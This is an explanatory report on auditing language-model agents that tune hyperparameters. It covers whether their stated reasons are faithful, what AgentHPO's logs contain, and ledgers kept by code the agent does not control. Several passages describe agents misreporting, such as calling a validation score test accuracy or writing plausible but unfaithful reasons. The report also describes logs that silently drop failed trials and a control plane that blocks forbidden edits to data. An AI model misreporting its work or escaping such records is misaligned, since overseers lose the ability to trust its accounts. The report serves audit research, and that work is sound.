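# Auditing language-model agents that tune machine-learning models: what their logs and stated reasons show

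## How a language model tunes another model, and what an audit asks

Hyperparameters are the settings of a machine-learning algorithm that its users fix before training starts. The best-known is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Others include the number of layers in a neural network and the number of examples it processes at a time. Finding good values takes many attempts, and in recent years researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for some of this work. The language model reads the results of earlier attempts, proposes new settings and often writes a sentence explaining why. Auditors of such a tuning agent review the prompts, replies, scores and written reasons to establish how the agent arrived at the final settings and how reliable its explanation of them is.

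### Hyperparameters, trials and automated machine learning

Training produces a model's parameters, also called its weights. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe parameters as an output of the learning algorithm and hyperparameters as an input to it. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. A trial consists of choosing a configuration, training a model with it and scoring that model on validation data, which are examples not used in training.

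*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) explains that the only general way to find out how well a configuration scores is to train a model with it, and that a single training run of a standard image classifier on a small dataset can take more than two hours on a rented cloud machine. The same configuration can also score differently on two runs, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order.

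The choice can decide which method looks best. Franceschi and colleagues cite an experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. After careful tuning, logistic regression, a much older and simpler technique than neural networks, reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% for one convolutional neural network and 92.22% for a stronger one. They also report that automatic tuning raised the win rate of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself.

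People long did this tuning by hand, and many still do. Both surveys object that manual tuning is hard to reproduce. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the steps a person took to reach a final configuration are hard to trace. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, software carries out such steps. *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (Gu, You and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into preparing data and features, selecting a model and its hyperparameters, and evaluating the result. This report is concerned with tuning.

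### The tuning loop

Let a_t stand for the configuration in trial t and y_t for its score. Before trial t the agent receives the history H_t, which lists the configurations and scores of all earlier trials. It returns a_t together with a stated reason r_t. Code outside the language model trains with a_t, measures y_t and adds the new trial to the history:

H_t → (a_t, r_t) → training → y_t → H_t+1

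The score depends on the configuration and on chance during training, but not on the stated reason r_t, so an agent could write nonsense beside a good configuration without changing the score. A reason can influence later trials only if the code copies it into a later prompt.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran loops of this kind on a small language model of about 50 million parameters. Each trial ran for five minutes on one graphics processor. The score was validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts unseen text, where lower is better. The search space had 14 hyperparameters, including the depth of the network (4 to 24 layers, starting at 8), a learning rate for its weight matrices (0.005 to 0.2, starting at 0.04) and the attention pattern (six options). The prompt gave the goal, the hardware,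 the permitted ranges and the earlier trials, including failures. The starting configuration scored roughly 0.99. Configurations that ran out of memory received a score of 100 so that every optimiser would learn to avoid them.

Whether such a loop records any reasons depends on its prompt. In one prompt, Ferreira and colleagues tell the language model to rewrite the whole training script and to put before it "one line explaining what you changed and why". In another, they confine the model to the 14 hyperparameters and forbid any explanation, so r_t is empty and an auditor has only choices and scores. They also switched off the thinking mode of their main model, Qwen3.5, so it produced no reasoning trace (text that a model generates before its answer). With the first prompt, the model therefore describes its change in the past tense before writing it.

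### Three classical optimisers

Long before language models were used for tuning, researchers wrote algorithms that choose a_t from H_t by a published rule. Three of these algorithms appear repeatedly in comparisons with tuning agents. Here, as in the experiments above, a lower score is better.

Random search ignores the history and draws each hyperparameter from a fixed distribution. For example, it might draw a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1, with equal probability for every factor of ten. This can still work well when few hyperparameters matter. Suppose that only three matter and that each must land in the right half of its range. Each draw then has a one-in-eight chance of success, and Franceschi and colleagues calculate that 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, regardless of how many unimportant hyperparameters are also tuned.

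After some random trials, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, splits the history H_t into a better group and a worse group. In one common version, the better group is the top 15% of trials, up to a limit of 25. TPE then builds a density, or smoothed histogram, of the values in each group, l(x) for the better group and g(x) for the worse. It draws candidate configurations from l(x) and proposes the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). If learning rates near 0.02 are common in the better group and rare in the worse, TPE will tend to propose something near 0.02. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, traces the letters to "lower" and "greater", since the better trials are those with lower scores, and classes TPE as a method that leans towards searching near configurations that have already worked.

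CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) repeatedly samples configurations from a probability distribution and uses their scores to update it. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes each new configuration as a draw from m + σN(0, C), where N(0, C) is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with one dimension per hyperparameter. The mean m sets the centre of the sampling distribution, the step size σ its overall width and the covariance matrix C its shape. The algorithm draws a set of configurations, ranks them by score and averages the better ones to get the new mean, giving the best the most weight. It also updates σ and C. If high learning rates do well only with large batch sizes, C can come to correlate the two positively, so that later draws tend to raise both together.

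### Recomputing a proposal

Each of the three methods is a function a_t = F(H_t, s), where F is the code, H_t is the history and s is the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator and determines every later draw. An auditor who has the code, the history and the seed can run the search again and should get the same a_t. Optuna's *FAQ*, part of the documentation for a widely used tuning library, shows how to make a search reproducible with one line of code, but gives two caveats. Trials that run in parallel add randomness that the seed does not control, and if training returns different scores for the same configuration, a repeated search will propose different configurations. The second caveat is less serious for an auditor than for a scientist repeating the experiment, because the auditor can feed in the stored scores and recompute only the proposals. Optuna stores the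 scores and hyperparameter values by default but not the trained models, so checking the scores requires extra records or fresh training.

The replay also shows why the optimiser proposed each configuration. For TPE, it shows which trials counted as good and what ratio each candidate received. For random search, the only reason is the random draw. Ferreira and colleagues consider CMA-ES especially easy to read because its mean is an actual configuration, σ is one number and C is a table with labelled rows. They therefore chose it for Centaur, a hybrid that shows this state to a language model. They note that TPE's densities are harder to put into words. The replay does not explain why a proposed setting, such as a learning rate of 0.02, trains well.

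A language model, by contrast, writes its proposal one fragment of text at a time. Given the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, software draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are; Ferreira and colleagues set it to 0.7. Gu and colleagues observe that such models often have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters and frequently give different outputs for the same input.

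An auditor who has the exact weights, prompt, seed, software and hardware can remove the randomness from a replay, which may then reproduce a_t and r_t word for word. A match would be good evidence that the log is genuine, but it would explain very little, because the model computes a_t from H_t through billions of multiplications and none of the intermediate numbers is labeled "better group" or "step size". If a company offers its model only over the internet, an outside auditor does not have the weights.

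A language model's stated reasons are easier to follow than a classical optimizer's covariance matrix, which few practitioners can interpret by eye. Gu and colleagues, whose list of language-model tuning systems includes AgentHPO, credit language models with a readability that traditional AutoML lacks. Bischl and colleagues suspect that users avoid the more sophisticated classical methods partly because they seem like black boxes. But the covariance matrix helps produce the next configuration, and it remains to be shown that the language model's stated reasons do too.

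### What happened, what it depended on, what computed it

In a hypothetical example, an agent lowers the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.02 in trial 12 and writes that trial 11 was unstable. An auditor can ask three questions about this, each requiring different evidence.

An auditor needs to establish what happened, such as whether trial 12 really trained with 0.02 and whether the score in the log belongs to that run. The code around the agent might have rejected the value and substituted a default, or the score might come from an earlier run. The auditor can settle this by checking the configuration file, the version of the code, and the output of the training job, without understanding the language model.

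*What did the choice depend on?* The log alone can't show whether the agent would still have proposed 0.02 if the history had shown a smooth trial 11, because it contains only the history the agent actually saw. To find out, the auditor has to change that entry, ask again several times, because the model's answers vary from one draw to the next, and compare the proposals. If the agent goes down to 0.02 just as often after a smooth trial, the instability made no difference to that choice, regardless of the reason given in r_t.

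*What internal computation produced it?* Two models could respond identically to every altered history but compute their responses differently. One might lower the learning rate because of an internal representation of instability. The other might halve it after any poor score, a habit learned from tuning guides in its training text. To tell them apart, an auditor needs access to the weights and to the values that pass through the network as it writes "0.02", and a method for interpreting those values.

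### Faithful and plausible reasons

The agent's sentence about trial 11 bears on the last two of these matters, but the fact that it makes sense does not show that it describes how the agent decided. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its decision. Lowering the learning rate after an unstable run is standard advice, so the agent's reason is plausible, and it may even be good advice. But a correct argument for solving the task is independent of the process by which the model decided, according to a definition by Camburu quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023).

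Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot measure how faithful an explanation is by judging its quality, since anyone who already knew how the model decided would not need the explanation. They argue that good results do not measure faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they show when to trust the answer, although they have nothing to do with how the system reached it. By the same logic, someone reviewing a tuning agent's logs cannot conclude that its stated reasons are faithful because they seem good or because its scores steadily improve.

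*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) did find a positive correlation between plausibility, as graded by another language model, and faithfulness on two language tasks, but urged caution because the sample was small. Even a firm correlation across models would not show whether a particular sentence in a log is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose and kind of input. They also found that many existing tests assume that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. An auditor who adopts that assumption for tuning agents can treat evidence about dependence as evidence about internal computation, but the assumption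 would hide any difference in reasoning between the two models that both halve the learning rate.

### Three things to explain

The word "explanation" also causes confusion in this field, because a tuning run involves at least three things to explain. One is the trained model it produces. Established tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, for instance which words led a classifier to label a review negative. They don't explain why anyone trained that classifier with a learning rate of 0.02.

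Another question is how the hyperparameters affect the score. Often a few of them account for most of the variation, which Franceschi and colleagues call low effective dimensionality. An analysis of the trials might show that the learning rate mattered greatly and the attention pattern hardly at all. This is a finding about training, and it would hold even if a person, TPE or random search had picked the configurations.

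The agent's reasons for its choices are a separate question. An agent may spend trial after trial on a hyperparameter that has no effect, or settle on an excellent learning rate because the number is common in published code. Tools for explaining trained models do not carry over easily to agents. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that SHAP compares results with and without each contributor, but an agent's components depend on one another so tightly that most such combinations do not run at all. They add that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation behind an output. They would like to trace an agent's decisions across many steps instead, but they report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of their intermediate states.

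## What tuning agents record and what their developers claim for it

A tuning agent needs a record of its earlier trials to propose the next one, so even developers who give no thought to auditing end up with a log. Many developers present this log, with the agent's written reasons, as an answer to the old complaint that automated tuning is a black box. AgentHPO, an early and often-cited system, shows what such a log contains and how much of this claim its developers tested.

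### How AgentHPO builds its log

Liu, Gao and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, split the work between two language-model agents. The Creator chooses configurations, and the Executor trains with them and writes up the results. Before the first trial, the user describes the dataset, the model, the goal and the permitted range of each hyperparameter in ordinary language. Each trial then has four steps:

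1. The Creator reads the log so far and returns a configuration a_t with its reasons r_t.
2. The Executor writes the new values into the configuration file, runs the training script and reads the output.
3. The Executor summarises how training went and what score it reached.
4. The code appends the configuration, the reasons and the results to the log as one entry.

After the last trial, the Creator reads the whole log and writes a final analysis, which names the best configuration, comments on each hyperparameter and suggests further experiments.

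In the basic tuning loop, the history H_t holds only configurations and scores. AgentHPO's algorithm adds the reasons and the Executor's summaries, so a sentence that the agent wrote in trial 3 can influence its choice in trial 8. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe the log as a memory. This helps an auditor, because the record of the run is also the material that the Creator worked from. But it lets errors spread, since a language model writes the summaries, and if it misreports a score, later choices will rest on the wrong number. (A ledger, written by code that the agent does not control, would keep the measured score separate from the agent's account of it.)

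The prompts in the paper's appendix leave some doubt about what the Creator sees. It gets the history by calling a tool, and the tool's description mentions loss and accuracy under different settings but no reasons. To find out whether the model could see an old reason when it made a choice, an auditor would need the tool's output for that trial. This is a lot of text to keep, since the agents read about 267,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote about 15,000 in an average tuning task with GPT-4.

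### What Liu and colleagues claim and what they tested

Liu and colleagues argue that people often trust manual tuning more than AutoML because they cannot see why AutoML chose a configuration. They say AgentHPO addresses this by supplying the best configuration together with "its corresponding reasoning", and that it increases users' trust. *AgentHPO* (Liu, Gao and Li, 2025), the version published at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning, repeats the claim about interpretability and trust.

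Liu and colleagues' main experiments measure performance. On 12 machine-learning tasks, AgentHPO with GPT-4 scored on average 6.66% better than random search after ten trials. It also scored 1.52% better than a "human" benchmark, which was the best result from 100 random-search trials and involved no tuning by a person. The researchers did not survey users about trust or test whether any stated reason matched what drove a choice. In discussing explainability, they show extracts from the logs and compare their style. They say GPT-4 gave more detailed reasons than GPT-3.5 and drew on earlier trials.

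Liu and colleagues came closer to studying how the agent chooses when they asked it to minimise a simple function of two variables, such as (x − 3)² + (y − 5)², without showing it the formula. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both started near the middle of the range. GPT-3.5 then moved somewhat randomly before closing in on the minimum. GPT-4 went almost straight to it on one run and explored widely first on another. The researchers liken these paths to the established search methods of gradient descent, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. But many procedures can produce the same path, and the researchers did not compare the paths with the agent's stated reasons.

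The appendix prints log entries from two runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and these show some limits of the claim. GPT-3.5 produced its best configuration in trial 7, but the entry lists nine values and gives no reason for any of them. This may be partly due to the prompt, in which Liu and colleagues tell the Creator to describe its reasoning in lines marked "Thought" but to put only the proposed hyperparameters in its final answer. The printed entries contain no Thought lines.

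GPT-3.5 does give reasons in its final analysis, after all the trials. It recommends "larger batch sizes (e.g., 128)", although the run's first trial used 256 and the permitted values went up to 512. It also describes trial 7's 82.82% as test accuracy, but the entry for that trial lists it as validation accuracy. The difference matters because the agent picks the winning trial by validation score, and a score used this way tends to overstate the winner's performance.

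GPT-4's best trial, its fourth, is much better documented. The agent commented on each value, for example that a learning rate of 0.0001 "has shown promise in Experiment 3" and that a batch size of 96 lies between two sizes it had already tried. An auditor with the full log could check both comments. But 96 is not among the five batch sizes the paper lists as permitted for this task, and the printed entry does not show whether the training script accepted it. In another comment, the agent justified more epochs (passes through the training data) by saying that a learning-rate scheduler needed them. The listed hyperparameters include no scheduler, so only the training script could show whether there was one.

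None of the four printed trials has a training curve as long as the agent requested:

| Trial | Epochs requested | Last epoch listed | Validation accuracy at that epoch | Final accuracy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trial 1 | 100 | 70 | 75.28% | 81.45% |
| GPT-3.5, trial 7 | 150 | 75 | 81.17% | 82.82% |
| GPT-4, trial 1 | 100 | 45 | 78.59% | 80.41% |
| GPT-4, trial 4 | 150 | 50 | 80.99% | 82.45% |

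Early stopping, which ends training once validation results stop improving, could explain the short curves. GPT-4 recommends it in its first trial, but no entry records whether the training script used it or which epoch produced the final accuracy. Both GPT-3.5 curves contain a figure higher than the final accuracy, so that accuracy was not simply taken from the best epoch. There is probably an innocent explanation in the code, but someone with only the log could not tell how long these models trained or which version of each model produced the score.

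### Later claims for reasoning text

Later developers have made similar claims for other kinds of text. In *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, a short statistical description of a dataset and asked for ten configurations at once, without a trial loop. In one version, the prompt also described earlier tasks and configurations that had worked well on them. With these earlier tasks in the prompt, the combined predictions of the ten resulting models beat an average of 72.7% of human submissions across 22 Kaggle data-science competitions. The average was 70.4% without the earlier tasks, and 70.0% for configurations drawn at random from those tasks.

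Attia El Hili and colleagues list interpretability as a further advantage because, they say, the reasoning traces show how the model relates a dataset to past examples. Their evidence is a few selected excerpts. In one, about predicting the age of abalone, the model notes that an earlier task on the age of crabs looks similar, then lists settings that worked there. The two tasks are similar, since both involve regression with one categorical feature of three values. The score comparison also suggests that the model makes some use of the earlier tasks, but an average over 22 competitions cannot show that the crab task influenced the abalone configurations. Testing that would require removing the crab task from the prompt and querying the model again.

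Another excerpt shows why a reason's truth and its faithfulness are separate matters. The model leans away from using XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, on a dataset with missing values. Its stated reason is that XGBoost "requires handling missing data externally", which is wrong because XGBoost's tree models accept missing values. This mistaken belief may still be what steered the model away, in which case the explanation is faithful to the choice even though it is false.

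Saadallah, Andó and Orosz (2026), in *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting*, compared explanations written under two conditions. Their system, LLM-AutoOpt, first runs Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past scores to pick the next trial. It then passes the best trials to a language model, along with statistics about the data and a description of the network. They call this added information meta-knowledge. On a weather dataset, the system's average forecasting error was 1.11, compared with 1.19 for Bayesian optimisation alone and 1.90 for the language model without meta-knowledge.

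Saadallah and colleagues found that without meta-knowledge, the model's explanations were generic and included little beyond references to earlier errors. With meta-knowledge, the explanations related the model's changes to the network or the data, for example by giving underfitting as the reason for lowering dropout. (Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and underfitting means the network has not learned enough even from its training data.) The researchers conclude that practitioners can "audit, trust, and potentially reuse" what the system reveals.

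The comparison does not support so strong a claim, because it covers one dataset and the authors describe the difference in the explanations without measuring it. A model that has just read about the network's dropout can mention dropout whether or not that information affected its choice. It is easy to verify that the system's dropout is lower than the Bayesian trial's in all three reported comparisons, for instance 0.10 instead of 0.43, but whether underfitting was the reason remains open. Without meta-knowledge, the language model chose very different settings, including up to 200 epochs of training instead of 30 or 40, so the information as a whole probably affected its choices, but this does not show which piece of information mattered for which setting.

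Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the newest and boldest claim in November 2026. They wrote in *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* that reasoning text offers a systematic way to interpret their searcher's "internal decision-making mechanisms". They translate every configuration into a string of digits, show the model past strings with their scores, and have it pick the most promising string from a pool of untried ones. They sorted the reasoning from 2,500 search steps on each of two tasks into six patterns. In one, which they call positional anchoring, the model writes that a certain digit in a certain position goes with very high or very low scores. They report that the model shifts from trying varied configurations early in a search to exploiting such anchors later.

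An auditor can test such a statement against the history by counting. The digits also make it harder for the model to repeat textbook advice, because it does not see the words "learning rate". But the training gives little assurance that the text describes how the model chooses. Hu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking the best candidate and for presenting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Neither reward measures whether the reasoning led to the pick. The best argument on their side is that the model writes its reasoning before it answers, so the text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Even so, sorting the texts into patterns describes only what the model writes, and claims about its internal mechanisms need separate evidence.

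In a different design, part of the explanation guides the search. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the language model assigns weights to a fixed list of search criteria before each proposal, which the developers say makes the balance between exploring and exploiting explicit and adjustable. An auditor could recompute the effect of such weights if ordinary code applied them, as with the step size in CMA-ES, but if another language model read them, the auditor would have to test whether its proposals followed them. In both cases, the choice of weights would remain unexplained.

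### One log entry, four claims

These disputes are easier to follow in a single sentence. The following entry is constructed for illustration and comes from no real run:

> Validation loss rose after epoch 6, so I cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003; this should reduce overfitting.

An auditor can check the factual claim that the validation loss (the model's error on the validation data) rose after epoch 6 if the log records that loss for every epoch. The configuration files for the two trials show whether the learning rate changed as stated. The AgentHPO entries would not be detailed enough for the first check, because they list only every fifth epoch and so skip from 5 to 10.

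The agent also claims in the entry that the rise was a sign of overfitting and that a high learning rate contributed to it. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. A log that includes the training loss can help check this, because if that loss rose too, unstable training would be a better diagnosis. The evidence is sometimes mixed, as in GPT-3.5's first AgentHPO trial, where validation loss rose from 0.67 at epoch 10 to 0.84 at epoch 45 but validation accuracy improved from 77.0% to 81.8%. Testing whether the learning rate contributed would require further training runs in which only the learning rate changes.

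*LLMZero* (2026), which applies agents to the reinforcement learning of other language models, reports that even the latest models often misread specialised training metrics. For example, they consistently confused a limit on how far each update may change the trained model's behaviour with a limit on the length of its answers. The developers therefore added human-written descriptions of 12 metrics to the prompt.

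When the agent writes "so I", it is making a claim about why it chose. As with the unstable trial 11 earlier, the log cannot confirm this claim but can sometimes refute it. If the prompt contained only final scores and no per-epoch losses, the agent could not have based its choice on what happened after epoch 6.

Finally, the agent predicts less overfitting. The next trial can test this if someone has chosen a measure, such as the gap between training loss and validation loss, and little else changes. But agents often change many settings at once. GPT-4's best AgentHPO trial differed from its first in seven of nine hyperparameters, so its higher accuracy cannot be attributed to any one of them. Results also vary by chance between training runs, which makes the test harder to interpret. Even a correct prediction only supports the agent's view of training; it does not show that this view determined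 the agent's choice.

### What logs leave out

Even these limited checks require a complete log, but conversation logs often have gaps and may lack the model's raw reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 returned its reasoning to Attia El Hili and colleagues, but a company that serves a model online can withhold the reasoning or send only a summary. A summary is another place where the account can differ from what the model wrote, and an auditor cannot check it without the original.

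The exact model version matters for anyone who wants to repeat a query. Liu and colleagues name dated versions, such as gpt-4-1106-preview. Attia El Hili and colleagues report using DeepSeek-R1 with a temperature of 1 and otherwise default settings. If a provider updates the weights or defaults behind a name, the name no longer identifies the model and settings that were used.

Logs may also omit answers that the surrounding code discarded or changed. Attia El Hili and colleagues move any number outside the permitted grid to the nearest permitted value. When a categorical choice is invalid or the format is broken, their code discards the answer and asks again. They say that this happens rarely, but the agent could argue for a learning rate of 0.07 in its trace while the model is trained with 0.05. If the log keeps only accepted answers, the agent will also look more reliable than it was.

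Shortening the history in the prompt can also mislead an auditor. In Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model, Ferreira and colleagues give the language model the five best configurations, the last 20 trials and a summary of the CMA-ES state. An auditor who reads the full history may see an obvious warning in trial 9 and conclude that the model ignored it at trial 60, even though the prompt for trial 60 no longer contained the warning. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs the exact prompt for each trial.

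The language model also proposes only 30% of Centaur's trials, and CMA-ES proposes the rest, so the log has to identify the source of each configuration. It has to identify fixed defaults too. In *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tuning agents, every task begins with a baseline run completed before the agent does anything. If that baseline turns out to be the best configuration, none of the agent's written reasons explain it. An agent's own trials can also include defaults. AgentHPO's Executor has instructions to keep unchanged settings in the configuration file, so each trial may depend on values that the agent never considered.

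It may be unclear whether a training log came from an actual training run. Gu and colleagues describe AutoML-GPT, in which a language model writes an imagined training log for a configuration and uses it to guide tuning. They mistakenly classify AgentHPO as another system that predicts results without training, but its Executor runs the training script. Real and imagined logs can look alike, so an auditor needs the training job's output to tell them apart.

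### False security and unmeasured decisions

Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that relying too much on textual explanations can give users a false sense of security, especially if they know little about machine learning. Such users may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the model is fully optimised, when the system has made unstated assumptions or overlooked an ambiguity in the task. The survey's example of good record-keeping is Text-to-ML, which stores prompts and responses so that users can trace decisions.

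How much those records can explain depends on how the system divides the work. According to *Large Language Models Synergize with Automated Machine Learning* (2024), which introduced Text-to-ML, the language model suggests candidate methods and hyperparameter values and writes the code for each part of the program, rewriting a part until it passes automatic tests. A separate optimisation algorithm then uses a history of complete programs and their scores to decide which combination to try next. The stored prompts and responses can therefore show where a candidate value came from and how many attempts the code took, but not why the search selected that value. That information would have to come from the optimiser's own records. A user who treats the conversation as a full account of the final program would make the kind of mistake that the survey warns about.

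Developers have done little to measure whether their agents' decisions are sound. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, reviewed 23 agent-based systems, including Text-to-ML. All 23 papers judged their system by its performance on the final task, using measures such as accuracy or Kaggle competition rank. None had a quantitative measure of decision quality at each stage that was independent of the final result, and none examined in its evaluation how a different decision would have changed the outcome.

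The count of zero for decision quality depends on a strict definition. Twenty of the 23 papers included an intermediate check, such as a pass-or-fail test of the code or an experiment that removed one component. One system, I-MCTS, has a language model score candidate steps out of 100. Du and colleagues exclude such scores because they are used to steer the search and mostly predict final performance, so a well-argued decision and a lucky one could score alike. This exclusion is reasonable for an audit, though a looser definition would have given a higher count. Du and colleagues also had a reason to look for a gap, since they propose an evaluation agent to fill it in the same paper.

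They describe their selection of 23 systems as representative but not exhaustive, and it covers only systems that automate several stages of machine learning. AgentHPO is not among the 23, but its evaluation likewise reports scores for all 12 tasks and none for the reasons in its log.

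## Tests of record-keeping: ledgers the agent does not control

In AgentHPO, a language model writes part of the log. For *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, Wong (2026) built a tuning system in which ordinary code keeps the record instead, ran 1,445 trials with it and released the ledgers. Several things went wrong in the experiments, which is partly why they are informative.

### One trial, step by step

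Wong's "governed harness" divides the work among three components. A manager, typically a language model, proposes one change to the settings. A worker applies the change and runs the training script. A control plane, made of ordinary code, checks and records what the other two do and decides whether to keep the change.

In one task, the manager tunes a neural network that separates a detector's faint signals from noise. The score is the validation AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random signal above a random piece of noise, so higher is better here. A trial goes as follows:

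1. The manager reads the current settings, the best score so far and, in some runs, a list of earlier trials. It proposes one change and gives a one-sentence reason.
2. The worker prepares the edit, and the control plane checks which files it touches. Only the training script is open to changes. An edit to the data, or to the code that splits the data, ends the trial as a failure before any training.
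3. The control plane writes a small guard file, and the worker starts training. If the machine crashes, the guard file stays behind, and no new trial can start until an operator has entered the interrupted one as failed.
4. The control plane reads the score from the training output.
5. It keeps the change if the score beats the best so far and discards it otherwise.
6. It appends one record to the ledger, with the proposal, the reason, references to the edit and the training log, the score, the decision and any failure category. Then it deletes the guard file.

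In a 20-trial run on this task, the manager first lowered the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The network scored 0.7747, and the control plane kept the change. The second proposal, a small amount of dropout, scored 0.7738, so the control plane discarded it. Over the whole run, the control plane kept four changes and discarded five. The other 11 proposals failed a check before training because they were impossible or would have changed nothing.

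### 1,445 trials and an unexplained failure

The same control plane ran all six tasks, with only a short configuration file to adapt it to each:

| Task | Trials | Kept | Discarded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector signals | 245 | 44% | 51% | 5% |
| Logistic regression on synthetic data | 450 | 8% | 45% | 46% |
| Credit risk | 230 | 13% | 60% | 26% |
| Bank marketing | 230 | 13% | 55% | 32% |
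| Speed of a numerical calculation | 50 | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| Small language model | 240 | 6% | 24% | 70% |

Altogether, the control plane kept 236 changes and discarded 662, and 547 trials failed. A list of best scores would not include the failed trials.

The worst failures came in the language-model task. In half of its 240 trials, the manager saw no record of earlier attempts, and all 120 of those trials failed. Three of the four runs with a record improved the score, but the fourth failed from start to finish. Wong could not verify that the runs had begun from the same files, so he leaves the cause undetermined and does not rule out a fault in the computing setup. The results therefore do not establish that an agent needs a record of earlier attempts to tune this model.

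Each of the 120 failures has a full ledger entry with the category "runtime error", so an auditor can tell that the trials took place and that the training program stopped with an error every time. To find out what caused each error, the auditor would need the program's own output, which the ledger refers to but does not contain.

### A log that records only successes

To test what happens without these safeguards, Wong also paired normal runs on two tasks with runs that had no guard file, did not block forbidden edits and wrote no record when a trial failed. A separate observation log counted every trial in the unprotected runs.

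On the bank-marketing task, 13 of the 20 unprotected trials failed, and the ledger held only the other seven. On the language-model task, all 30 failed, which left no ledger. The two unprotected runs lost 43 of 50 trials, and the protected runs lost none.

The 86% figure follows from the design, because if code writes nothing when a trial fails, the share of missing trials equals the failure rate. Wong acknowledges this and adds that the two tasks were chosen to cover different failure rates, so the combined figure is not typical. The same rule would have dropped 547 of the 1,445 main trials (38%), with losses ranging from 5% on the detector task to 70% on the language model.

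It is also unclear how many real systems keep such a log. The closest existing system that Wong discusses is AIDE, an agent that writes whole machine-learning scripts. Its released code saves a journal of all attempts after every step and marks the failed ones as buggy. This journal has different weaknesses, since each save overwrites the last one and the "buggy" mark can come from a language model's review. Ferreira and colleagues also kept failed trials in the history. The comparison is good evidence of what omitting failures does to a record, but it does not show that tuning agents commonly omit them.

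### What "100% provenance" measures

Provenance was complete in all 1,445 trials, including the 120 failures. To interpret this result, one needs to know that a hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody can find two different pieces of data that share one.

Wong counts a trial's provenance as complete if its record contains five identifiers, for the proposal, the edit, the run, the score and the decision. The control plane always writes all five, so 100% of trials were bound to count as complete, as the paper says. The identifiers are hashes of the trial's ID, not of the proposal, edit, run, score or decision themselves, so a program could compute all five before the trial began. When a proposal fails its first check, there is no edit, run or score, but the record still has an identifier for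 each.

Other ledger fields give stronger evidence. The patch hash is a fingerprint of the edit, so an auditor who has the edit can check that it is the one the worker prepared. But the public release leaves out the files containing the edits and the training output. Outsiders can recount the failures and re-derive every decision from the recorded scores, but they can't check a score against the training run that produced it. Wong had a milder form of this problem when a second program categorized 50 failures using only the ledger fields. Its categories differed from the control plane's on six failures, for which the deciding evidence was in the edit and training-output files.

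One ledger also breaks the rule that every trial gets exactly one record. After a crash in a language-model run, the first trial had no record and the second had two, one from the recovery tool and one from the trial that ran after the restart. Both records carry the same trial ID, so their five identifiers should also match. The ledger still has 30 records for 30 planned trials and a provenance score of 100%.

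Complete provenance also does not show whether the reasons are true. The prompt calls for "one sentence on why this might help", and a plausible reason meets that request even if it is not faithful. The ledger records which sentence went with each trial, so nobody has to rely on the agent's later recollection.

### Runs that started from the wrong place

Before each trial, the control plane hashes the files the worker is allowed to edit. This hash turned out to be one of the most useful fields in the ledger.

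Wong wanted to know whether a memory of earlier trials stops a manager from repeating bad ideas. Some runs gave the manager no memory, some a summary of earlier trials, and some a summary with the reasons for each trial. The prediction was that the summary would reduce repetition and that the reasons would reduce it further. In three small experiments, the share of proposals that repeated a rejected change was:

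| Experiment | No memory | Summary | Summary with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Third | 85% | 80% | 85% |

Only the second experiment came out in the full predicted order, but its result was unusable. The hashes showed that nobody had reset the training script between runs, so each run started from the settings the previous one left behind. The manager with reasons therefore began from the best settings found by the manager with a summary, and its first trial scored 0.7903. In the other two experiments, every manager started from the same files.

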